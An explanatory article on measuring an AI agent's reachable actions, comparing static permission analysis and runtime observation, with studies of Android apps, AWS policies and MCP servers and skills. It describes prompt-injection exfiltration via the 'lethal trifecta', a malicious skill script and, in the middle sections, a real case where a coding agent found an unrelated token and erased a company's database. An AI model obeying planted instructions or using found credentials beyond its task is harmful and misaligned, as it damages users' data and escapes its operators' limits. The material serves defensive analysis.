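# Static permission analysis and runtime observation as measures of an AI agent's reachable actions

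## Reachable, permitted and observed actions

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on files, accounts, websites or other systems. Its exposure is the harm those actions could do if the agent errs or an attacker misleads it. To estimate exposure, an analyst has to know which actions the agent can take. Static analysis works these out from access rules, tool declarations and code, without running the system. Runtime observation records what the system does when it runs, in tests or in real use. The two methods can give very different results for the same agent, partly because "what the agent can do" has several meanings. It may mean what the makers of its tools say the tools do, what its credentials permit, what it could bring about by combining its tools, or what it has done so far.

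### The parts of an agent

An office assistant might be able to read its user's mail, send mail and run commands on the user's laptop. Each of these abilities is a tool, a function that the model can call. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a survey of 177,436 public tools, separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something, and distinguishes narrow tools from general-purpose ones. The two mail tools are narrow. The command line is general-purpose. It is listed as a single tool, but it lets the model copy files, install programs, contact websites and run any other command a person could type.

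The assistant gets its mail tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The application that runs the model requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, then the application forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's July revision, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the user's request. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call. An analyst therefore cannot determine the order of the assistant's actions by reading its code, because the model chooses that order as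 it runs.

The assistant also has a skill, which is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out the usual format, which Anthropic made an open standard in December 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Agent Skills*). At first, an agent loads only the skill's name and description. It reads the instructions when a task calls for the skill, and opens any scripts when it needs them. The skill in this example tells the assistant how to prepare a weekly summary by finding the week's messages about a project, condensing them, and mailing the result to the team.

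### Five sets of actions

Declared actions are those that the developer of an app, tool or skill says it will use. For the assistant, they include the descriptions of the mail tools and, if filled in, an experimental field that lists the tools the skill may use without further approval. An MCP server can add hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data or that it may destroy data. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn in a blog post that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. A tool without hints is treated by default as one that may change and destroy things.

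Granted actions are what the access rules and credentials in force would allow the agent's identity to do. The idea is old in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, uses "principal" for the holder of such rights and "domain" for the set of objects a principal may directly access. For Gmail, Google offers one permission for reading, another for sending, and a much broader one that covers reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all of a user's mail. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest permission that meets their needs. Suppose the assistant's developer requested the broad one anyway, to save trouble later.

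Reachable actions are everything the agent could do in its deployment, including by chaining tools. Observed actions are what someone has recorded it doing. Needed actions are those a given task requires.

The table applies the five terms to the assistant, using the weekly summary as the task and an imagined record of forty runs. It shows reachable actions twice, before and after the assistant gains its command line. The payroll mailbox in the last row automatically sends a payslip to any employee who writes to it.

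| Action | Declared | Granted | Reachable with mail tools only | Reachable with commands too | Observed in forty runs | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages about the project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mail the summary to the team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read unrelated private messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanently delete mail | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
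| Mail a salary file from the laptop to a stranger | No | Each step separately | No | Yes | No | No |
| Obtain a payslip from the payroll mailbox | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Observed actions fall within the reachable set, provided nobody has changed the tools or credentials since the recording, because the agent must have been able to do whatever it did. No other pair of columns has a fixed relation. A task may need an action that the agent cannot reach, in which case the task fails. Over-privilege means holding or using more access than the task needs, and the assistant in the table does both. It holds a right to delete mail, which the summary never requires, and it reads messages unrelated to the project. The last column applies only to this task, since the same action can be proper under one request and excessive under another, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *SkillScope*.

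### Why reach and permission come apart

With only the two mail tools, the assistant has permission to delete mail permanently but no means of doing so, and an audit of its permissions would overstate the danger. If it also has the command line, and the mail credential is in a file that commands can read, it can present the credential to Gmail directly and use every right attached to it. Stein similarly describes how ChatGPT can get at a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with an access token. Removing one tool does not remove the action if another route remains. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* includes a real case of lost mail, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, in February 2026.

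The assistant could send the salary file to a stranger by combining two permissions that each look routine, reading files on the laptop and sending mail, although the access rules contain no line about sending salaries to strangers. The protocol's maintainers likewise say that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what other tools the agent has. They borrow Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker plants instructions in the untrusted content, and the model, which cannot reliably tell them from its user's instructions, fetches the private data and sends it out. Researchers have carried out such an attack through the description of a calendar event, with a calendar server and a tool for running code. The office assistant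 meets all three conditions even without a command line, because its inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reply.

The payslip case is stranger because no access rule gives the assistant any right over the payroll system. It can only send mail, and another program acts on it. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do to objects it can access directly, while its authority covers the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Bob has authority to read it if Alice sends him copies of the text. Permission corresponds to the granted set, and authority roughly to the reachable set. Bob's authority depends on Alice's behavior as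 well as the access rules, so the rules alone are not enough to determine it. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both.

This kind of gap led to a real loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the company's database and caused an outage of more than thirty hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The agent had been doing routine work in a test environment when it met a credential mismatch. According to ForkLog, it then looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and nobody there knew that it carried "blanket authority", a phrase quoted by Futurism.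 The agent could reach those rights only because it could search the files around it. A list of its tools would not have revealed the token or its rights. To find the danger in advance, someone would have had to search the same files and check what the token could do.

### Least privilege

The classical remedy is to keep the granted set close to the needed one. Saltzer and Schroeder call this the principle of least privilege (reprinted in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). They say every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse.

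The rights a program needs depend on how the system passes it a request. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that have the same result. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names and must open the files itself. Since the user could have typed any names, the program needs the right to open every file the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open, so the program needs access only to those two. The office assistant works like `cp`. Its user asks in words for a summary of the project's messages, and the assistant needs the right to search the whole mailbox to find them.

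Miller and Shapiro also find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle requires the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. It matters for the assistant because a developer who swapped the broad Gmail permission for the two narrow ones would remove the power to delete but change nothing about the payslip, the salary file or the trifecta.

### What each method offers at its best

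*Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) provides the standard comparison of the two methods, as applied to ordinary software. A static analysis uses the program text to build a model of the states the program could be in, then works out what could follow from them. The full set of states is far too large to model, so the analysis leaves out detail and treats anything the missing detail might have ruled out as possible. For example, if the assistant has no command line and the code of its sending tool refuses any recipient outside the company's directory, an analysis that does not track the directory's contents still has to assume that any address might pass. This approach makes the analysis sound, meaning that it omits nothing that could happen, but it also reports things that never will.

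The biggest unknown in an agent is the model, so a cautious analyst assumes it could call any tool, in any order, with any arguments. Miller and Shapiro describe a similar approach in thirty years of security research, which calculated limits on authority from permissions alone and so implicitly treated every program as hostile. Such a limit gives, in their words, a reliable "no" or "maybe". Accounting for the known behaviour of some programs gives a tighter limit. For example, an analyst who has read the sending tool's refusal rule and trusts it can change the "maybe" for sending to outside addresses to a "no".

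Runtime observation has the opposite strengths. It produces a trace, the ordered record of actions from one or more runs. A trace contains only real events, with the actual recipients and file names, so every action in it is definitely one the agent can take. An action's absence is no evidence that the agent cannot take it, because the trace doesn't cover runs that did not occur. An analyst can learn little from forty uneventful inbox summaries about what the agent will do on the forty-first, when the inbox contains a message with planted instructions. Ernst points out that an observer would have to watch every possible execution to be sure of missing nothing, and there are infinitely many. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that design errors that open unwanted paths to data go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use seldom involves trying those paths. They recommended line-by-line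 inspection of the software for that reason.

In the ideal case, then, the two methods enclose the truth from either side. Write O for the observed actions, R for the reachable ones and S for those that a sound static analysis reports. Then

O ⊆ R ⊆ S,

where the sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The uncertainty lies in the actions that belong to S and not to O, which the analysis could not rule out and no run has shown. For the assistant without its command line, a request to the payroll mailbox is one of these, and it could happen tomorrow. A message to an outside address is another, and the sending tool would refuse it. Neither the list of possible actions nor the record of past ones tells the two apart. The enclosure also depends on S being complete, and working analysers fall short of that: Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call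 Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, found that those for phone apps miss much of the code that runs.

There are three views on how to measure an agent's exposure. One would measure it from permissions and code, because an agent or an attacker could still cause damage with a permission that has gone unused for a year. Another would measure it from behaviour, because counting every possible action makes a cautious agent and a reckless one look the same if they have the same tools. The third would measure both, in the spirit of Ernst's call for analyses that blend the two approaches. The disagreement is largely factual: whether static analysis of a real agent finds every action, how much a record of past runs leaves out, and which of the two better predicts harm. There is also the problem of how to turn either kind of evidence into a measure that compares agents fairly.

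## Reading permissions in phone apps and cloud accounts

The case for measuring exposure from permissions comes mainly from two fields, Android phone apps and cloud accounts, where analysts have relied on static analysis for more than a decade. In *Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework*, Bartel, Klein and colleagues use an example to show why unused permissions matter. An app has permission to use the internet and the camera but contains no camera code, so no record of its behaviour would include a photograph. It also contains a library with a memory bug. An attacker who exploits the bug can run new code inside the app, and because that code holds all the app's permissions, it can take a picture and send it away. The attacker could not do this if the developer had left out the camera permission.

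### The Android manifest

Every Android app has a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the permissions the app requests, such as `READ_CONTACTS` or `CAMERA`. Android 2.2, the version examined in the first large studies, defined 134 permissions. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes three levels of permission. Normal permissions guard functions that could annoy the user, such as changing the wallpaper. Dangerous permissions guard functions that could cost money or reveal private information. The highest level covers powers such as deleting other apps, and Android in effect reserves it for software that comes with the phone. At that time, users saw the list when they installed an app and had to accept all of it or do without the app.

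Android enforces the list. An app has to request the user's contacts from another part of the system, and Android refuses the request if the app lacks the permission. Most such checks run in a separate system process whose code the app cannot alter. The Linux kernel underneath Android checks a few permissions, including internet access. In 2011, an ordinary app was granted exactly the permissions it declared, except any at the reserved level, because Android silently ignored requests for those.

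### Stowaway

Felt and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to find permissions that an app requests but has no code to use. It extracts the app's calls to Android, looks up the permission that each call needs, and identifies any permissions in the manifest that none of the calls need.

The lookup requires a map from calls to permissions, and Google had not published a usable one. Its documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 methods, and testing showed that it was wrong about six of them. The researchers therefore built Stowaway's map from runtime observation, although the tool is usually classed as static analysis. They modified Android to log every permission check, called the methods of its programming interface (API), and noted which checks each call triggered. An automatic test generator ran 60% of the 16,732 methods. A second tool, whose tests a person could edit, raised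 the coverage to 85%, and to nearly 100% in classes with at least one permission check. The finished map covered 1,259 calls that check a permission.

To analyse an app, Stowaway disassembles the compiled code and lists its API calls, the system databases it addresses, and the messages it exchanges with other apps and the system. Some calls are hard to find because Java programs can use reflection, which lets them build a method's name as text and then call the method by that name. Stowaway tracks text through the code to work out the resulting name. When it cannot determine whether an app reads or writes a database, it counts both. It also counts calls in code that never runs. Both choices make it understate excess permissions. If it fails to find a call, or the call is missing from the map, it overstates them and produces a false warning.

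Felt and colleagues applied Stowaway to 940 apps and checked 40 of them by hand. The tool had reported 42 unneeded permissions in 18 of the 40, and the manual review confirmed 39 of these permissions in 17 apps, a false positive rate of 7%. Stowaway flagged 323 of the other 900 apps, or 35.8%. The rate was 32.7% for the 795 apps in which the researchers could account for every reflective call, and 53% for the remaining 105, where they suspected some warnings were errors. About a third of the apps were thus over-privileged. Of the flagged apps among the 795, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

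Many of the extra permissions came from misunderstandings. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% sent a message asking the phone's own camera app to take the picture, in which case only the camera app needs the permission. Removing the unneeded permission from the manifest is good practice, but the app can still get pictures this way. The office assistant could similarly obtain a payslip through the payroll mailbox.

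### Building the map from source code

Stowaway's tests needed manual work that someone would have to repeat for each version of Android, and they could not reveal a permission check that no test had triggered. *PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) derives the map from Android's source code instead. The tool first finds every place where the system checks a permission. It then builds a call graph, a record of which methods can call which others, including calls between processes. It works backwards through the graph from each check to the methods an app can call, and records that those methods may need that permission. It repeats the search until no new checks appear. For Android 4.0, with 3.4 million lines of code, this took 33 hours on a desktop processor.

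For Android 2.2, PScout found 17,218 pairings of a call with a permission, compared with Stowaway's 1,259. The larger map hardly changed the results for real apps. Of 1,260 apps, 543 had at least one unneeded permission according to PScout's map and 564 according to Stowaway's. Most of the new pairings involved undocumented calls, which few apps use. Some were also wrong, because the graph can contain paths that no execution could follow. Au and colleagues estimated that at most 20 of the 292 pairings their apps used, or 7%, were errors of this kind. They also tested the apps that declared unneeded permissions by limiting them to the permissions on PScout's list and using an automatic program to operate them. No permission errors occurred, but the program reached more than 70% of both the interface elements and the API calls in only half the apps.

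At about the same time, Bartel and colleagues tried to remove the impossible paths. PScout assumes that a call to a general type of object could go to any of its subtypes. Their most precise method instead tracks which objects a variable can hold, so it follows fewer impossible paths. Without changes for Android, it also missed real paths, because Android creates its system services when the phone starts, outside the code under analysis. The method treated the variables for those services as empty and found no paths through calls to them. The researchers rewrote the code so that the services existed from the start. Of 468 methods that both maps covered, theirs listed fewer permissions than PScout's for 176, the same number for 289, and more for three. For one method that dismisses the lock screen, PScout listed five permissions and Bartel and colleagues listed one, which agreed with the documentation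 and with Stowaway's tests.

Their comparison with Stowaway is more useful here because the two maps address the same question, one through static analysis and the other through testing. The maps agreed on 552 of 671 methods. For the other 119, Bartel and colleagues found more permissions than Stowaway did. Some of the additions came from irrelevant code, such as debugging routines. Others were real requirements that the tests had missed. For example, a method that looks up a caller needs permission to read the phone's state only if the number is the user's voicemail number, and no test had tried that number. Bartel and colleagues concluded that testing gives a lower bound on the required permissions and static analysis an upper one, as Ernst's general account would predict. Their upper bound applies only to permissions checked in Android's Java code, so it omits the eight of the 134 permissions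 that Android checks elsewhere.

They also reduced the calculation for each app to a multiplication of matrices, so that the slow analysis of Android has to run only once. Suppose that Android had four calls and three permissions:

| Call | Location | Camera | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Track position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set volume | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take picture | 0 | 1 | 0 |

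An app that uses the first three calls has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by the table, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, gives (1, 0, 0), so the app needs only the location permission. If its manifest lists location and camera, the camera permission is unneeded. Bartel and colleagues call this difference between listed and needed permissions the permission gap.

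Bartel and colleagues found a gap in 94 of 742 apps from an alternative market (13%) and in 124 of 679 from Google's official market (18%). These rates are well below Stowaway's, but the samples are not comparable because Bartel and colleagues had discarded every app that used reflection or loaded code while running, which removed two thirds of their official-market sample.

### Android permissions since then

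Since Android 6.0, an app has had to request dangerous permissions while it runs, and the user can refuse. The manifest now limits what an app may ask for, while the permissions it holds depend on the user's answers. To find out which permissions were granted, an analyst has to check the settings of a particular phone as well as the manifest.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) covers 5,028 apps from Google's store, dated 2019 to 2023. The study found 321 distinct permissions. Excluding apps where it found none, benign apps averaged about 14 permissions and malicious apps 16. It counted an app as malicious if at least one antivirus program flagged it. Its main conclusion is that malicious apps have come to request fewer permissions, possibly to avoid detection. The raw counts it cites are weak evidence for this. The number of malicious apps requesting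 precise location fell from 101 in 2019 to 31 in 2023, but the number of malicious apps with any permissions fell from 110 to 33, so the proportion stayed above 90%. The decline comes from malicious apps in which the study found no permissions, which rose from 15 of 125 to 68 of 101. The study counted these apps as requesting nothing, so if it missed permissions in some of them, the trend is weaker than it appears.

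Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, examined 9,875 apps with at least ten million downloads each and found that 7,548 of them, or 76%, showed at least one sign of handling more data than necessary. These signs include unnecessary permission requests, calls that may collect too much data, and code that passes sensitive data to the network. Because the total covers more than unneeded permissions, it cannot be compared with Stowaway's figure of one third or show whether over-privilege has become more or less common.

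The maps also need constant updating. The tool in *Bamboo* (2025) uses a language model to find the pairings. It counted 567 in one core package of Android 7, 1,029 in Android 10, 956 in Android 14 and 96 in Android 15. The survey *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) calls for better maps of the versions since Android 8. An analyst who used a map for the wrong Android version could mistake a permission the app needs for an unnecessary one.

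### From an access policy to a formula

Cloud providers rent out storage and computing over the internet, and their customers control access with written policies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the provider with the best-documented methods. An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources to certain principals, such as users, programs or other accounts, sometimes under a condition. AWS refuses a request unless a statement allows it, and a statement that denies the request overrides any that allow it.

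These rules are simple, but their combined effect is easy to misread. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a university course folder. One statement let everyone read the folder, and another stopped students from reading the exam answers, so anyone in the world who was not a student could read the answers. The paper describes Zelkova, Amazon's tool for finding such errors. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

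The following policy, in simplified notation, controls a store of files called `records`. The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for anything.

```
allow  who: *  action: read  files: records/*
deny   who: *  action: read  files: records/private/*
       condition: requester's account is not 1111
```

The owner of account 1111 wants to know whether anyone outside the account can read this data. Using ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the two statements become

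A = (action is read) ∧ (file is in `records/`)

D = (action is read) ∧ (file is in `records/private/`) ∧ (account is not 1111)

and the policy permits a request exactly when A ∧ ¬D is true. The owner's question adds two requirements, that the action is read and that the account is not 1111. The solver then looks for a request that satisfies everything at once. A request from account 2222 to read `records/payroll.csv` does so, because the file is in `records/` but not in the private folder. The answer is yes, outsiders can read some of the data.

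If the owner changes the second statement to cover `records/*`, every outside read request that satisfies A also satisfies D, so none satisfies A ∧ ¬D. The solver finds no solution, so the answer is no.

That answer covers every possible request because the solver treats the account, action and file as unknowns. There are far too many account and file names to list, but the contradiction between A and ¬D holds for all of them. Testing a few requests could not establish this, and neither could searching for suspicious wildcards, because the safe and unsafe policies contain the same wildcard in the statement that allows access. Conversely, Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy appears to accept messages from only one source, but the condition also counts as met when a request names no source, so anyone can send to it.

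The analysis also needs no logs. Amazon offers it to customers in IAM Access Analyzer, and AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the service reports outside access whether or not anyone has used it. A separate report, on unused access, does use activity records. In the rare cases where the analysis cannot determine whether a statement lets an outsider in, it reports access anyway, to miss as little as possible. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS was already running it millions of times a day in 2018. For some policies, Zelkova cannot find an answer and returns "unknown".

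### Policy layers and borrowed roles

A negative result from the solver proves something only about the policy it was given, and several policies usually govern one request. Some are attached to the user and others to the resource. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains how they combine. Within a single account, a user can generally do what either the user's policy or the resource's policy allows. A permissions boundary limits the user's own policy, which can then grant an action only if the boundary also allows it. Organisation-wide policies narrow the result further, and a statement in any policy that denies the action overrides the rest.

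One exception is that a resource's policy can grant access directly to a named user in the same account even if the user's permissions boundary does not mention it (AWS, 2025). An auditor who read only the user's policy and the boundary, and found the action in neither, would wrongly conclude that the user could not perform it.

A role is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily, so their own policy may not list everything they can do. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the role's permissions replace the caller's own for as long as the caller uses the role's credentials. For example, a reporting program whose own policy permits only taking on a maintenance role could, once in that role, delete whatever the role can delete. The caller can attach a further policy when it takes on a role, but this can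 only narrow the role's permissions. In AWS's example, a role may list, read, write and delete files in a store, and the additional policy removes the permission to delete. A statement in the store's own policy that denies deletion to everyone would stop every role from deleting files there.

A program can also use one role's credentials to take on another, which AWS's *Methods to assume a role* calls role chaining. To find everything the program could do, an analyst has to follow each chain to its end. Static methods can handle such sequences. In *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, Shevrin and Margalit (2023) used model checking, which searches the states a system can pass through, and found multi-step attacks across tens of accounts in under a minute. Access Analyzer has a separate mode for access from inside an organisation. It evaluates user, resource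 and organisation-wide policies together with permissions boundaries, for up to 70,000 users and roles.

### An enforced, finite vocabulary

These methods work because Android and AWS each have a finite list of permissions and check requests against it. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. AWS has more than 20,000 distinct actions across over 400 services (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *IAM Policy Autopilot*), and it publishes them in machine-readable form. An analyst can therefore describe any program in terms of these permissions without understanding its purpose. Because the platform enforces the permissions, they also limit what the program can do directly.

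Filieri and colleagues built a cloud counterpart of Stowaway. It extracts a program's calls to AWS, looks up the actions they require, and writes a policy that permits those actions. The resulting policies were sufficient to run nine of ten test applications and permitted about a tenth as many actions as the best selection of AWS's ready-made policies. Some required actions do not appear in the program's code. For example, when a program stores a file in encrypted form, the storage service can call the key service on the program's behalf, and the program needs permission for that call. The tool finds such cases only because AWS documents which services call which others.

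The three false warnings in Stowaway's hand-checked sample came from apps that did things its map did not cover. Two ran a shell command, and the third displayed a web page that asked for the user's location. Android still checked a permission each time, so the researchers could add those cases to the map. The permissions are also coarse. Android's internet permission covers every website, and Liao and Xing point out that the system controls which data an app can access but leaves the developer free to decide what to do with it.

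Gmail enforces a defined set of permissions for the office assistant's mail, checking each request against those the user has granted. The nearest equivalent for the command line is the laptop's access rules, which by default let a command do almost anything its user could do.

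## Reading an agent's tools, declarations and code

Few agents have anything like Android's manifest or AWS's list of actions, but an analyst can still read the program that runs the model, the descriptions of its tools, the source code of its MCP servers and the text of its skills. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. Testing an agent by running it requires a realistic environment, which is expensive, and the agent may cause harm during the test. Reading its code avoids both problems. An analyst can also do it early in development, when a risky design is still easy to change, and can apply the same criteria to many agents and versions. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses behaviour that appears only in complex environments, the ways an agent adjusts to a user's replies, and the effects of outside services it depends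 on.

### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They read orchestration code, the software that passes input to the model and carries out its calls, and scored it on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, describe the agent's potential impact, and the other three describe how well people can oversee it.

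| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications at each level | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | Isolated container | Internet and the local machine | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible but finite | No set end | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
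| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

Most scores depend on a few settings. For example, AutoGen's parameter for human involvement has the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three levels. Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on a final score for each. The last column gives Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all five attributes it was 0.64.

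Raters agreed least about actions, the attribute most relevant to measuring exposure. AutoGen has a setting that controls whether an agent may run code, and the scoring guide assigns the highest score to any application that leaves it on. But developers can also write their own tools or add a second framework, and either can give the agent abilities that don't appear in AutoGen's settings. Cihon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of scoring actions to this. A rater would have to find and understand every custom tool to be sure of the score.

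The kappa for actions is also low partly because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most cases belong in one category. Eight of the ten applications ended up at the top level for actions. If the raters' individual scores had the same split, two raters would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they actually agreed about 78% of the time. On the same assumption, they agreed about orchestration about 80% of the time, only slightly more often. The larger problem is that the action score hardly distinguishes the ten applications, since nearly all can run code.

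The score for human involvement is a single setting, so it cannot capture a system in which some parts ask the user for approval and others do not. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one subagent that consults the user while the others act alone, yet Dream Team received the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest. The score also does not show what the user is approving, which could be each mouse click or only the final answer.

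Reading the code showed how much a framework's defaults matter. Developers readily adopted AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. AutoGen also runs an agent's code in a container by default, which stops the code from altering the host machine. One application, Composio, consistently overrode that default and ran code outside the container. An analyst could find such overrides in thousands of projects without running any of them.

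### A census of tool descriptions

Stein surveyed far more tools by reading only the public description of each tool's server, so the survey covers declared actions. The tools come from 19,388 MCP servers on GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools by whether they read data (perception tools), analyse it (reasoning tools) or change something (action tools). Fourteen people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them. Six experts checked the distinction between narrow and general-purpose tools and agreed with the model on 72%.

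To rate the stakes, Stein used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks, and standard tables linked the tasks to occupations. In an O*NET survey, workers in each occupation report how their decisions affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or money, and their answers are converted into a score from 0 to 100. Each tool received its occupation's score, and scores above 75 counted as high stakes.

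This method can rate any number of tools, but it rates each one by the occupation it is associated with, not by the actions it allows. A tool that processes medical images gets the score of a medical occupation even if it cannot prescribe anything, and Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support their less consequential subtasks. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more high-stakes action tools than this pattern would predict. The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

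In Stein's best-known result, action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because demand grew for general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Stein measured usage by downloads and did not observe agents calling the tools. Download figures were available for about a fifth of the servers. They count installations, excluding remotely run servers and organisations' private copies. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect developers trying tools out.

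Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a developer who installs a browser server only to read web pages also adds to the count for its clicking and typing tools. The figures are good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can change things, but weak evidence of how often agents use them to do so. The installations still matter to an analyst interested in reachable actions.

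### Sensitive calls in server code

A server's description may omit some of what its code does. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, therefore examined the source code of 2,562 servers from the MCP Market directory. They preferred static analysis because runtime monitoring can miss implicit behaviour and servers can evade it. Their program parses each file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and checks the function calls in it against a database of sensitive ones. If errors in a file prevent parsing, the program searches the text for known patterns instead. It does not examine the code of third-party libraries.

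The analysis found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%) and system calls, such as those that start another program, in 1,237 (48%). It found file calls in 613 (24%) and calls that handle memory directly in 25 (1%).

Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers contain more dangerous code. They report 1,837 sensitive calls in servers with at most ten stars on GitHub, far more than in any other group. But the totals for their popularity groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study. The figures evidently count servers, most of which have few stars. Dividing the number of servers that use each kind of call by the size of the group reverses the conclusion for system and file calls:

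| GitHub stars | Servers | With network calls | With system calls | With file calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular projects probably contain more code, so each kind of call is more likely to appear in them. The pattern does not show that they are more dangerous, since a server may need a sensitive call to do its job, as one that fetches web pages needs the network. To judge the risk, an analyst has to find out which addresses the code can contact and whether the model chooses them. Li and colleagues examined a few servers in this way. One of them, blog-publisher, runs commands to manage a blog's files without checking the input it puts into them, so an attacker could insert other commands.

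Stowaway could identify excess permissions because each Android app requests a definite list of them. MCP servers often run directly on the user's machine with little isolation, and inherit broad access without requesting it. If the office assistant's mail server ran this way on the laptop, it could read the salary file even if its developers never intended it to open files. Li and colleagues doubt that a list of permissions drawn up in advance could easily fix this, because a phone app has a fairly well-defined purpose, whereas an MCP server passes on whatever requests the model makes.

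### Permissions for skills

Stein expects tool lists to become less informative as agents rely more on general-purpose tools, and suggests that analysts also track skills, which describe what the tools are used for. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manifest for skills, modelled on Android's. The manifest's vocabulary has 21 kinds of protected object in eight groups, including storage, networks, secrets and hardware. Each kind has its own permissions, such as `READ_FILE` for files or `POST_WEB` for sending data to a website, and each permission has a protection level. The vocabulary also covers things a phone does not have, such as subagents and the text a skill loads into the model's input. Pan and colleagues include that text because a skill can change what the agent decides to do before it calls any tool.

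SkillGuard enforces the manifest while the agent runs. It translates each tool call into a permission from the vocabulary and checks whether the skill has declared it. A shell command could need almost any permission, so SkillGuard has a second agent read the command and any scripts it refers to and work out which permissions it needs. In the paper's example, an attacker adds a backup step to a skill for editing documents, and the backup script sends the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard blocks this because it requires `POST_WEB`, which the original skill never declared.

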